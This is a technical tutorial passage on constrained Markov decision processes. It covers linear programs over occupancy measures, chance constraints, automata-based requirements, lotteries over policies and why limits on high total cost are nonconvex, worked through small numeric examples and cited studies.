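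In the example, the multiplier on the limit is 55. At step 2, going fast gives $11-55\times0.2=0$, the same as going carefully, so $V_2=0$. At step 1, going fast gives $5-55\times0.1=-0.5$, so the agent goes carefully and $V_1=0$. The objective is $55\times0.15=8.25$, which matches the earlier optimum. The multiplier also gives the gain from loosening the limit. Raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.16 would add $55\times0.01=0.55$ to the average reward.

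Schmid and colleagues write their program in this form, with a cost to minimise instead of a reward, and point out that its values may not identify the best actions. Only the value of the starting state appears in the objective, so the value of a state that good policies avoid can be too high without affecting the optimum, and an action that leads there may look as good as the best one. They therefore solve a second program, which keeps $\lambda$ fixed at its optimum and gives every state a positive weight in the objective. This forces all the values down to their correct levels. Even correct values leave ties between actions, as at step 2 of the example, and a policy that meets the limit has to break them in the right proportions, as the next section explains.

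The value form is useful when the states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, because it allows approximation. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, used it for the simpler task of maximising the probability of a safe arrival, without any reward. They write the value function as a weighted sum of a fixed number of given functions, so only the weights are unknown. They then replace the infinitely many constraints, one for each state and action, with a random sample of them.

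Kariotoglou and colleagues prove that if all the constraints hold, the resulting function is never below the true maximum probability of success. Because the function can overestimate that probability, a designer who must meet a required probability still has to measure how often the resulting policy succeeds.

### Discounted rewards with an undiscounted limit

When rewards are discounted, using the discounted linear program from the first section for the safety limit too would require only one set of unknowns, but it would also discount the accidents.

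Suppose the owner discounts with $\gamma=0.9$ and an accident ends the run. The discounted program counts an accident at step 2 as only 0.9 of an accident, so it lets the agent go fast at step 2 with probability $0.15/0.18$, or about 0.83. The true accident probability is then about 0.167, above the limit of 0.15.

The correct limit also changes the best policy. Going fast at step 2 now gains only 9.9, or 49.5 per unit of risk, compared with 50 per unit at step 1. The agent should therefore always go fast at step 1 and use the remaining 0.05 of its risk allowance at step 2, which means going fast with probability 0.28 in the runs that reach step 2. The discounted reward is 7.475, compared with 7.425 for the policy that was best without discounting. Discounting shrinks later rewards but not later risks, so the rate at which the agent should trade reward for risk changes at every step. In an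 endless problem, the best action in a given state can therefore depend on how much time has passed.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, deal with this by adding the discount to the state. A variable $\phi$ starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\gamma$ at every step, and the agent's cost at each step is multiplied by $\phi$. Two binary variables record whether the run is still safe and whether it has just become unsafe for the first time. Both totals are then undiscounted sums, and for any fixed weight on risk, a stationary policy on the larger state is optimal.

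Unlike the flag, $\phi$ takes a new value at every step, so adding it to the state is like adding a step counter with no upper bound. Cordiano and colleagues approximate the value function with a neural network instead of solving a linear program. If the last step is fixed, none of this is necessary, because the state already includes the step number. One multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and leaves the limit unchanged.

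For a problem with finitely many states and no final step, a designer can cut the problem off at some late step and have the agent follow the safest available policy from there, counting that policy's remaining risk toward the limit. The lost reward is at most what the agent could have earned after the cut-off. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a cut-off after 1,000 steps loses at most 0.0043 out of a possible total of 100.

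Cordiano and colleagues point out that a limit on endless runs can hold only if the probability of a first violation at step $t$ shrinks fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay below $\delta$. This is possible even when disturbances have no maximum size. Suppose a controller halves the expected squared distance from a target at every step, starting from 0.01, and the unsafe set begins at a squared distance of 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being unsafe at each step is at most the expected squared distance at that step, so the sum over all steps is at most $0.01+0.005+0.0025+\dots=0.02$.

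Discounting has the opposite effect when the limit is on the probability of never reaching a goal. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, writes this probability as the long-run share of steps spent outside the goal. With an absorbing goal, that share is 0 for runs that arrive and 1 for runs that don't. To combine it with an expected total cost, he replaces the long-run share with a discounted one, in which a run that arrives after $\tau$ steps counts as $1-\gamma^{\tau}$ of a failure. This overstates the probability of failure, so every policy that meets the discounted limit also meets the true one. The overstatement shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A run that succeeds after 50 steps counts as about 0.4 of a failure when $\gamma=0.99$, but only 0.005 when $\gamma=0.9999$.

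### From a flag to an automaton

A flag is a small memory that changes its value according to a fixed rule as the run goes on. Computer scientists call such a memory a finite automaton, and one with more values can track more complicated requirements. Suppose a robot must collect a parcel at a depot and then take it to an address, without entering a flooded area before it has delivered. Four values are enough:

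| Current value | Robot enters the depot | Robot enters the address | Robot enters the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Loaded | Empty | Failed |
| Loaded | Loaded | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

As with the flag, each new state pairs an original state with a value of the automaton. The larger model is called the product of the original model and the automaton. A lower limit on the probability of success becomes a lower limit on the probability of ever reaching "delivered". The linear program for the model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps now has up to 2 million unknowns.

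Designers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software can translate every formula of this language into an automaton, but in the worst case the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A long requirement can therefore make the product far larger than the original model.

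Some requirements concern endless runs, for example that a robot must keep returning to its charger forever. No finite part of a run settles whether the run meets this requirement, so the automaton has a rule about which of its values must recur infinitely often and which must not. Requirements that an automaton can check this way are called ω-regular, and they include everything that linear temporal logic can express.

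The calculation still reduces to the probability of reaching certain sets of states, called end components. The agent can stay in an end component forever by choosing suitable actions, and can get from any of its states to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in some end component and from then on visits all of its states infinitely often. The probability of meeting the requirement is therefore the probability of settling in an end component that satisfies the automaton's rule.

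*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2007) uses linear programs to handle several ω-regular requirements at once. Satisfying one requirement with high probability may force a low probability for another, so the method approximates the Pareto curve, the set of combinations of probabilities in which none can rise without another falling. The approximation takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Searching the graph of possible transitions is enough to decide whether the requirements can hold with certainty or with some positive probability, although the policy may still need both memory and randomisation.

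PRISM, a program that calculates whether a probabilistic model meets given requirements, later adopted these techniques. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties*, a page of its manual, describes three kinds of query. The simplest checks whether any single policy meets several limits at the same time:

`multi(P<0.01 [ F "error1" ], P<0.02 [ F "error2" ])`

Here `F` means "eventually". An ordinary PRISM query such as `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` checks whether every policy meets the limit, whereas a `multi` query checks whether at least one policy meets all the limits. Replacing the limit on the first error with `Pmin=?` gives the lowest probability of that error among the policies that meet the limit on the second. Replacing both limits with `Pmin=?` gives an approximate Pareto curve.

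Queries can also include expected total rewards. In the version of the example where an accident ends the run, the owner's problem would be

`multi(R{"reward"}max=? [ C ], P<=0.15 [ F "accident" ])`

where `C` stands for the cumulative total. By default, PRISM solves such problems by repeatedly updating estimates of the values of all states. It has a linear-programming option, but that option can't handle time limits or Pareto curves. A user who wants it for a task with a deadline can put the step number into the state, as the linear programs above do.

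Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, study how to maximise the probability of one ω-regular requirement while keeping the probability of another at or above a set level. They argue that combining the two into a single requirement can hide an important trade-off between them. In their first example, one action is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Another has a better chance of a safe arrival but enters an unsafe state in 40% of runs. A policy that maximises the probability of a safe arrival always takes the risky action, whereas one that maximises the probability of reaching the target, while requiring at least a 90% probability of staying safe, takes it only a quarter of the time.

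The linear program describes how runs move between the maximal end components of the product. For each component, it has unknowns for the probability of settling there to satisfy the objective or the constraint, and for the probability of leaving by each exit. A flow-balance equation requires the probability of entering a component to equal the probability of settling in it or leaving it.

In the paper's worked example, action $a$ leads with probability 0.75 to a component where the agent can satisfy both the constraint and the objective, and otherwise to a dead end where it can satisfy neither. Action $b$ leads to a component where the agent can satisfy only the constraint. From there it can move to a component where it can satisfy only the objective. If the constraint must hold with probability at least 0.9, the agent can enter the dead end with probability at most 0.1. The optimal policy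 chooses $a$ with probability 0.4 and $b$ with probability 0.6, which satisfies the constraint with probability $0.3+0.6=0.9$ and the objective with probability 0.3.

For endless runs, a solution of the program may not correspond to any stationary policy, even on the product. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the objective is to visit a marked state infinitely often, but the agent must avoid doing so in at least 90% of runs. A stationary policy visits the marked state infinitely often with probability 1 if it gives that state any chance at every opportunity, and with probability 0 if it gives it none. The agent can solve the problem by choosing at random at the start, with a 10% chance of visiting the marked state forever and a 90% chance of avoiding it. They prove that, in general, there is always an optimal policy that makes one random choice at the start between two stationary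 policies on the product. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, the random choice is unnecessary.

The same authors also consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. It tries every action in every state repeatedly, estimates the probabilities and solves the program for the estimated model. These policies converge to an optimal one that meets the constraint, but no bound can guarantee how close they are after a given number of trials, because a transition too rare to have occurred so far can determine whether the agent is able to stay in a set of states forever.

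## Getting a policy out of the linear program, and what can go wrong

The linear program with a flag returns numbers $x_t(s,f,a)$. Dividing them as in the first section, separately for each value of the flag, gives a policy.

Take the two-step example in which the run continues after an accident and the owner caps the probability of any accident at 0.15. The optimal solution has $x_1(\text{fast})=1$, and at step 2 it has these values:

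| Situation at step 2 | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| No accident at step 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Accident at step 1 | 0.10 | 0 |

Dividing each entry by its row's total gives the policy. The agent goes fast at step 1. At step 2 it always goes fast if it has had an accident, and otherwise goes fast with probability $0.25/0.9$, or about 0.28. The average reward is $5+11\times0.35=8.85$, and the accident probability is $0.1+0.2\times0.25=0.15$.

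### Why one limit needs only one random choice

This policy randomises in a single situation. The first section explained why by counting the positive entries at a vertex (corner) of the feasible region. That count needs care if the agent never visits some states, because the linear program still includes equations for them.

The column of an unknown consists of its coefficients in all the equations and the limit. At a vertex, the columns of the positive unknowns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If $x(s,a)$ is positive, the agent visits $s$ and every state to which $a$ can lead from $s$, so the column of $x(s,a)$ has only zeros in the equations of unvisited states. With $k$ visited states, the columns of the positive unknowns can therefore have nonzero entries only in $k$ equations and the limit, so there are at most $k+1$ such columns. Each visited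 state has at least one positive unknown, so at most one visited state has two, and none has more.

The example has three visited states (the start and the two situations at step 2) and four positive unknowns. A second limit would allow a fifth, so the agent might randomise in two states, or among three actions in one state. Some solvers use interior-point methods, which can stop between several equally good vertices. The policy is then still optimal, but it may randomise in more states than necessary.

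Solving the dual instead again gives a price of risk of 55 and the same tie at step 2 if there has been no accident. The probability of an accident is 0.28 if the agent always breaks the tie by going fast, and 0.1 if it always breaks it by going carefully. Only the mixture in the table gives exactly the 0.15 that the owner allows.

### The optimum as a lottery over two policies

Because the state includes the step number, a run visits each state at most once. The agent can therefore make its one random choice before the run starts and remember the result, so the optimal policy is equivalent to a random choice between two deterministic policies.

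In the example, one policy always goes fast, earning 16 with an accident probability of 0.28. The other goes fast at step 1 and then carefully unless there has been an accident, earning 6.1 with an accident probability of 0.1. Choosing the first policy with probability 0.28 and the second otherwise earns 8.85 with an accident probability of 0.15, as before.

In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues reach this result by a geometric argument that also covers continuous states. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its average cost and its probability of a safe run. A lottery over two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so lotteries fill the gaps between the deterministic policies. The lottery with the lowest average cost that meets the limit lies on the edge of the filled region, and each point on that edge is either a deterministic policy or lies between two of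 them. In a finite model the edge consists of straight segments. With continuous states it can be curved everywhere, and then a single deterministic policy is optimal.

The two policies can be computed by searching for the right penalty on risk. With a fixed penalty in place of the limit, dynamic programming works backwards from the last step to find a best deterministic policy, which depends on the state and flag. The penalty must go up if that policy is too risky and can come down if it is safe enough. Each trial halves the interval that contains the right penalty.

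For the example, their formula gives a starting interval from 0 to $16/0.15$, or about 107. The search tries the values 53.3, 80, 66.7 and 60. At 53.3 the best policy always goes fast, and at 60 it is the policy that earns 6.1, so four trials find both policies that the lottery needs. In general, the possible loss from stopping early at least halves with each trial. In a test with a simulated vehicle, 20 trials brought it below one millionth.

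A designer may not want any randomness in the policy, for instance because an operator needs to predict what the machine will do. Ruling out randomness lowers the reward in the example from 8.85 to 6.1. It can also make the problem much harder to solve. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost below a bound. The paper proves that deciding whether a stationary deterministic policy can do this is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

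### Runs that may never end

With a fixed last step, the division always gives an optimal policy. If there is no fixed last step and the agent can wait somewhere safe forever, the program may return a value that no stationary policy achieves.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a state where it can wait or take a risky action. The risky action leaves it there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to the goal or the unsafe state, where it stays. Suppose a run that leaves the starting state ends in the goal with probability 0.8 and in the unsafe state with probability 0.2, and the probability of entering the unsafe state may be at most 0.1.

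A stationary policy takes the risky action with the same probability each time the run is in the starting state. If that probability is positive, however small, the run eventually leaves the starting state and ends in the unsafe state with probability 0.2. So the only stationary policy within the limit never takes the risky action, and it never reaches the goal. A policy that flips a fair coin once at the start, then either always takes the risky action or always waits, reaches the goal with probability 0.4 and the unsafe state with probability 0.1.

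Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if the risky action ends badly in 1% of the runs that leave, and the limit is 0.99%, stationary policies that respect the limit never reach the goal, while a lottery reaches it with probability 0.98.

The agent doesn't need to remember the lottery's result if it knows the time. Runs that follow the risky policy gradually leave the starting state, so they make up a shrinking share of the runs still there. If the agent takes the risky action with probability equal to that share at each step, it has the same chances of success and failure as under the lottery. The probability is 0.5 at the start, about 0.26 after ten steps and about 0.11 after twenty. It falls fast enough that the agent may never leave the starting state.

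The linear program for such problems has two sets of unknowns. For each state and action, $z(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time that the agent spends on that pair, and $y(s,a)$ describes how the run gets there. In the example, the optimal solution has long-run shares of 0.5 for waiting, 0.4 for the goal and 0.1 for the unsafe state. It also has $y=5$ for the risky action, so the agent takes that action five times on average. Each time, the agent enters the goal with probability 0.08 and the unsafe state with probability 0.02. Multiplying these by 5 gives 0.4 and 0.1, the same as the long-run shares.

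The usual method takes the action probabilities from $z$ in states whose long-run share is positive, and from $y$ in all other states. The resulting policy always waits in the starting state, so the agent never reaches the goal. Taking the probabilities from $y$ first gives the policy that always takes the risky action, which violates the limit.

Omidi and colleagues combine the two, using an older construction by Krass and Vrieze. The agent begins with the policy from $y$. In each state it visits, it switches for good to the policy from $z$ with probability

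$$\frac{z(s)}{z(s)+y(s)},$$

where $z(s)$ and $y(s)$ are the sums over the actions in that state. In the starting state this is $0.5/5.5$, or one in eleven. If $q$ is the probability of eventually reaching the goal, then

$$q=\tfrac{10}{11}\,(0.08+0.9\,q),$$

which gives $q=0.4$. A stationary policy that waits one time in eleven fails because it returns to the risky action afterwards. The switching policy never returns, and a single binary marker is enough to record that it has switched.

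In a larger example, with six states and a required safety probability of 0.85, the switching policy reaches the goal with probability 0.537. The stationary policy that the usual recipe produces from the same solution reaches it with probability 0.383 and is safe with probability 0.957, which is more than required. The policy used before the switch reaches the goal with probability 0.591 but is safe with probability only 0.813. A different stationary policy might do better than the one the usual recipe produces.

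The gap was smaller in a simulation of a ship crossing a windy river towards a port. The ship must avoid the banks and an island, but it can anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water. With a required safety probability of 0.95, the optimal policy anchors permanently in 87% of runs and reaches the port in 8%. At 0.85 it reaches the port in 40%. At 0.65 the limit no longer restricts the ship, which reaches the port in 67% of runs and never anchors permanently. Across twelve safety levels, the switching policy reached the port up to 16% more often than the stationary one, and equally often at three of them.

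The problem disappears if the agent is certain to reach the goal or the unsafe set whatever it does, because the expected numbers of visits are then finite and the division works as it does with a deadline. A designer can check this by confirming that there are no end components outside both sets, where the agent could stay forever.

There may also be no optimal policy when a discounted cost is combined with an undiscounted requirement. In an example by Savas and colleagues, the agent must reach a target with probability 1. Waiting is free and moving to the target costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving at once costs 1, moving with probability 0.01 at each step costs about 0.09 on average, and moving with probability 0.001 costs about 0.01. Lowering the probability always lowers the expected cost, but an agent that never moves violates the requirement. Savas and colleagues prove that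 stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the infimum of the cost, and they give an efficient test for whether an optimal policy exists.

### What the agent does after a violation

The policy that earns 8.85 always goes fast at step 2 after an accident, despite the 20% risk of another, because a second accident uses none of the allowance.

This also affects what the agent does before any accident. Going fast at step 1 earns 5 and causes an accident with probability 0.1, after which the agent can collect the 11 at step 2 without using any more of the risk allowance. Going fast at step 1 is therefore worth $5+0.1\times11=6.1$, or 61 per unit of risk, compared with 55 at step 2, so the agent takes the risk at step 1. Without the $0.1\times11$ term, it would be worth only 50 per unit, and the agent would go carefully at step 1.

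The owner can prevent this by removing from the linear program the option of going fast after an accident. The optimum is then 8.25, and the agent averages 0.15 accidents per run instead of 0.17.

In general, the optimal policy after a violation is the best policy for the remaining steps with no safety limit. It doesn't depend on the penalty on risk, so Schmid and colleagues compute it once and reuse it in every trial of their search. They compared their method with an older one that penalizes every unsafe step instead of penalizing each run at most once. In a vehicle simulation, both methods kept the vehicle out of a restricted area in 90% of runs. The new policy had a lower average cost (7,260 against 7,580) because it kept driving through the area after entering it, while the older policy left as fast as possible.

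In another test, the aim was to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with probability 0.75. Below that level, the stock almost never recovered. The new policy caught 130 units on average, against 122 for the older policy. When the stock was in serious danger, the new policy tended to take whatever fish remained. The older policy avoided repeated penalties by deliberately crashing the stock only near the end.

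### Policies that give up

If the objective is to keep costs low, the agent may even violate the limit on purpose in some runs, because failed runs can have a low cost. Schmid and colleagues (2026) show this with a one-step example that requires a success probability of 0.25. The agent can do nothing, which costs nothing and always fails, or try, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The best policy for the usual problem tries in only half of the runs and fails on purpose in the rest, so its success probability is exactly 0.25 and its average cost is 0.5.

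They found the same behaviour in simulations of a delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps while avoiding obstacles. The cost was the sum of the robot's chosen speeds, and the required success probability was 0.6. Under the usual optimal policy, the robot sometimes stayed near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. In one set of obstacles, raising the required probability changed how often the robot stayed near the start but not the average cost of the successful runs. With the requirement at 0.6, the policy mostly uses the permitted 40% chance of failure to keep the robot near the start, whereas a designer might expect it to take a shortcut that fails 40% of the time.

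Adding a fixed penalty for each failed run doesn't change the optimal policy unless the penalty is large. The Lagrange multiplier on the risk limit already acts as a penalty for failure, and a smaller added penalty only replaces part of it. In the two-step example, a penalty of up to 55 for a run with an accident leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Above 55, the agent takes less risk than the owner allows.

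Schmid and colleagues instead count only the cost of safe runs. At the end of each run, a weight between 0 and 1 determines how much the run counts towards both the average cost and the required success probability. An unsafe run never helps to meet the requirement, so its weight can be zero. A safe run with a very high cost can also get a weight of zero. The agent then gains nothing by making high-cost runs unsafe, which would lower the average if every safe run had to count.

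Several policies can then be equally good. In the single-step example, trying every time and counting half of the successes gives the same counted cost, 0.25, as trying half the time and counting all of them. A second optimisation picks the safest of these policies, which tries every time and succeeds in half of the runs.

With the same required success probability of 0.6, the average cost of the delivery robot's successful runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs. The paper also reports costs for four other arrangements of obstacles:

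| Obstacles | All runs, usual policy | All runs, safe-only policy | Successful runs, usual policy | Successful runs, safe-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 12.53 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 | 11.39 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 10.16 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 5.93 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The usual policy has the lower cost over all runs in every arrangement, because that is what it minimises. Its failed runs cost less than 1 on average because the robot hardly moves. The safe-only policy lowers the cost of successful runs most in arrangements with a risky shortcut, and hardly at all in the simple arrangement.

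This remedy requires adding the running total to the state, because whether a run's reward counts depends on the run's total cost. The two-step example shows why the agent also needs the total during the run. Suppose the owner values only the reward from accident-free runs. At step 2, an agent that went carefully at step 1 has earned nothing yet, so going fast raises its expected counted reward by $0.8\times11=8.8$. An agent that went fast at step 1 has already earned 5, which it would lose in an accident, so going fast raises its expected counted reward by only $0.8\times16-5=7.8$.

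The best policy under the limit of 0.15 therefore goes fast at step 1 with probability 0.5, and goes fast at step 2 only if it went carefully at step 1. Its average reward from accident-free runs is 6.65, against 6.45 for the policy that earns 8.85 in total. At step 2, the agent cannot tell from the step number or the flag whether it went fast or carefully at step 1.

For the robot, Schmid and colleagues divided the area into 50 by 50 cells and the running total into 225 levels, which increased the number of states from 2,500 to 562,500. Finding the best policy for one value of the risk penalty took between 80 and 110 seconds. The section on solving the total-cost problem exactly explains when tracking a running total makes the problem too large to handle.

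### When the original behaviour is acceptable

Schmid and colleagues distinguish between reversible and irreversible violations. Their example of a reversible one is a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the usual 23 °C. The occupants are a little uncomfortable, but the building can cool down again, and the energy saved in the meantime is a real saving. The usual problem suits this case because the costs of violating runs matter as much as those of any others. Their irreversible example is an airline that minimises fuel. A crashed aircraft's unburned fuel is not a saving, so runs that end in a crash shouldn't lower the average.

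Reversibility alone doesn't determine which limit fits. If each further hour above 23 °C does more harm, a limit on the expected number of hours fits better, as it did for the scraped bumper. Schmid and colleagues (2023) describe the usual problem as suited to tasks that restart from the same state many times and in which the constraint stops mattering once the agent has broken it. One example is a machine that makes parts in batches, where one flaw ruins the whole batch. After a flaw, the machine should finish the batch as cheaply as possible.

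Under the same policy, a delivery service makes no attempt to reach some customers, which the company may not accept even if it meets its overall success rate. For a robot that has hit one person, the next collision matters as much as the first. A designer can handle the robot without a running total, by making it stop after a collision or by adding a separate limit on what it does while the flag is set. Stopping prevents further harm, but a stopped robot uses no energy, so if the objective is to save energy, a collision can still be the best way to end a run.

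## Why a limit on high total cost does not fit the linear program

Adding a flag turned the owner's accident limit into one constraint in a linear program. The owner's other limit, which lets the agent spend more than 1 unit in at most a tenth of its runs, also caps the probability of a bad run, but a flag doesn't make it linear.

### Three policies with the same occupancy measure

Suppose the agent goes fast half the time at each step. It can do this in at least three ways, which differ in how the two choices go together:

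| Policy | Fast twice | Fast, then careful | Careful, then fast | Careful twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin toss at each step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One toss: fast twice or careful twice | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One toss: fast at step 1 only or at step 2 only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under all three policies, each of the four unknowns $x_1(\text{fast})$, $x_1(\text{careful})$, $x_2(\text{fast})$ and $x_2(\text{careful})$ equals 0.5, so the average reward is 8 and the average spending is 1. The agent overspends only when it goes fast twice, so the probabilities of overspending are 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Only the policy that goes fast exactly once per run meets the owner's limit of 0.1.

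The three policies have the same occupancy measure but not the same probability of overspending, so no function of the occupancy measure, linear or not, can equal that probability for every policy. Any constraint on the occupancy measure allows all three policies or excludes all three.

The occupancy measure does bound the probability that the agent goes fast at both steps. If the agent goes fast with probability $p_1$ at step 1 and $p_2$ at step 2, the probability of both lies between $\max(0,\,p_1+p_2-1)$ and $\min(p_1,p_2)$. When $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both one half, these bounds are 0 and 0.5, and the two single-toss policies attain them.

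The accident limit has the same problem on a smaller scale. If runs continue after an accident, the three policies have at least one accident with probability 0.145, 0.14 and 0.15, in the order of the table. A flag that records past accidents solves this, but a similar flag for overspending doesn't solve the budget problem. After one step the agent has spent at most 1 unit, so the flag is still 0 in every run. Going fast at step 2 then breaks the budget in only some of those runs. To tell which ones, the agent needs to know the amount spent so far, which the next section adds to the state.

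*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating what a learning agent should achieve. It distinguishes objectives that depend only on the occupancy measure from those that depend on the probability distribution over whole runs. The limit on high total cost depends on the distribution over whole runs.

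They consider only stationary policies, for which the distinction matters less. The division formula recovers a stationary or Markov policy from its occupancy measure, and the policy determines the probability of every run. So among Markov policies, the probability of overspending is a function of the occupancy measure. In the example, this probability is $p_1p_2$, which is not linear.

### Which sets are nonconvex

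A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear equations and inequalities always describe a convex set, so they cannot describe a nonconvex set exactly.

The Markov policies that meet the owner's limit are the pairs $(p_1,p_2)$ with

$$p_1\,p_2\le 0.1 .$$

This set contains $(1,0)$, which goes fast only at step 1, and $(0,1)$, which goes fast only at step 2. Their midpoint is $(0.5,0.5)$, the policy that tosses a separate fair coin at each step. It overspends with probability 0.25, so it is outside the set, and the set is not convex.

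This can cause a method that improves a policy by small changes to stop at a policy that isn't the best. At $(1,0.1)$ the agent earns 6.1, and no small change within the limit earns more, because slowing down a little at step 1 allows only a tenth as much extra speed at step 2. The best Markov policy is far away at $(0.1,1)$ and earns 11.5.

Statements about this nonconvexity are often imprecise. Yi, Lu and Wu, in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call the set of policies that satisfy such a limit generally nonconvex, and Lu and Yi say much the same. This is true if policies are described by their choice probabilities, but then the set of policies that satisfy an ordinary limit on an average cost is generally nonconvex too.

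Suppose a driver takes a toll road with probability $p$ at step 1 and, once on it, uses the express lane with probability $q$ at step 2, for a fee of 1. The average fee is $pq$, so limiting it to 0.1 gives the same curved region. Here the occupancy measure makes the limit linear, because the probability of being on the toll road and choosing the express lane is itself an unknown, $x_2(\text{toll road},\text{express})$, which must be at most 0.1. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the same change of variables for discounted costs, which turns a nonconvex problem over stationary policies into a convex one over occupancy measures.

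The change of variables does not make the limit on high total cost linear. An agent is in the same state at step 2 whether it went fast or carefully at step 1, so none of the program's variables equals $p_1p_2$. The occupancy measures of the Markov policies that meet the limit form the same curved region as the policies themselves.

### Lotteries over whole policies

The nonconvexity disappears if the agent may choose a whole policy at random at the start. Suppose it follows policy $\pi$ with probability $w$ and policy $\pi'$ otherwise. Then

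$$\mathbb{P}(D>C)=w\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(D>C)+(1-w)\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi'}(D>C),$$

and the average reward is a weighted average in the same way. If two policies meet the limit, every lottery over them meets it as well.

The example shows how this fits with the nonconvex set above. There are two ways to average the policies "fast only at step 1" and "fast only at step 2". Averaging their choice probabilities gives a separate coin toss at each step, and the total cost then exceeds the threshold in a quarter of runs. If a single coin toss picks the policy for the whole run, the total cost never exceeds the threshold.

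The set of achievable pairs of average reward and overspending probability over all history-dependent policies is therefore convex. In the example, the four deterministic choices give the pairs $(0,0)$, $(5,0)$, $(11,0)$ and $(16,1)$, and randomizing among them gives every point in the triangle they span. The best reward in the triangle with an overspending probability of 0.1 is 11.5. The agent earns it by going carefully and then fast in 90% of runs, and fast both times in the other 10%.

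Without lotteries, Markov policies don't achieve every point in the triangle. They achieve $(0,0)$ and $(16,1)$ but not the point halfway between, $(8,0.5)$, because a Markov policy that overspends in half of its runs earns at least 10.5. In this example the owner wants a high reward and has no use for the missing points, so the best Markov policy does as well as the best lottery.

Xu and Mannor use the same averaging to show that randomising never raises the highest achievable probability of meeting a target. A randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones, so its success probability is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one of them is at least as likely to meet the target. Randomising can still help when the limit is on the probability and the objective is something else. The best deterministic policy within the owner's limit earns 11, while the lottery earns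 11.5.

A linear program for the total-cost limit therefore exists. It has one unknown $q_i$ for each deterministic policy $i$, the probability of drawing that policy. With $R_i$ for the policy's average reward and $v_i$ for its probability of overspending, the program is

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i q_iR_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_iv_i\le\alpha,\qquad \sum_i q_i=1,\qquad q_i\ge 0 .$$

This linear program has two constraints, so some optimal lottery uses at most two policies, as with the accident limit. But the program is too large, because the first section's model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps has $10^{50{,}000}$ deterministic Markov policies, and many more that use the history.

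Restricting the smaller program to the occupancy measures compatible with the limit does not generally work. If the agent may use its memory, these measures also form a convex set, and in the example they are the ones with $p_1+p_2\le1.1$, by the lower end of the range given earlier. But there is no such simple formula for a general model, and even when there is one, the division formula can return a policy that violates the limit. For example, if $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=0.6$, an agent that remembers its first choice can go fast with these probabilities and overspend in only 10% of runs. The division formula returns the Markov policy that makes the two choices independently, which overspends in 30%.

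### Why a price on overspending does not restore dynamic programming

For the accident limit, a penalty on risk replaced the constraint, and dynamic programming found the best policy for each penalty rate. The right rate exists here too, because the achievable pairs form a convex set. In the example, the rate is 5, since going fast twice earns 5 more than going carefully and then fast, and raises the probability of overspending from 0 to 1. At this rate, the best reward minus penalty is 11, and adding back the allowance of $5\times0.1$ gives the correct optimum of 11.5.

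The difficulty is to find the best policy for a fixed price. Dynamic programming relies on the Bellman recursion, which computes the value of each state from the values one step later:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The linear program requires that everything the agent can still gain or lose depends only on its current state. A penalty $\lambda$ on average cost meets this requirement, because one can subtract $\lambda\,c_t(s,a)$ from the reward at each step. A penalty on high total cost is a single deduction of $\lambda$ at the end of a run whose total cost exceeds $C$, and the current state doesn't show whether the deduction applies.

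It is impossible to spread this payment over the steps. Suppose there were charges $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the choices at steps 1 and 2 whose sum was 1 after going fast twice and 0 otherwise. Adding the equations for "fast, fast" and "careful, careful" gives

$$g_1(\text{fast})+g_2(\text{fast})+g_1(\text{careful})+g_2(\text{careful})=1 .$$

Adding the equations for "fast, careful" and "careful, fast" gives the same four charges on the left but 0 on the right, a contradiction. If the designer charged 2.5 for each fast step, the total charge for going fast twice would be right, but an agent that went fast once would be charged 2.5 for a run within the budget. Charges in proportion to spending always have this effect, because they penalize average spending and not the probability of passing the threshold.

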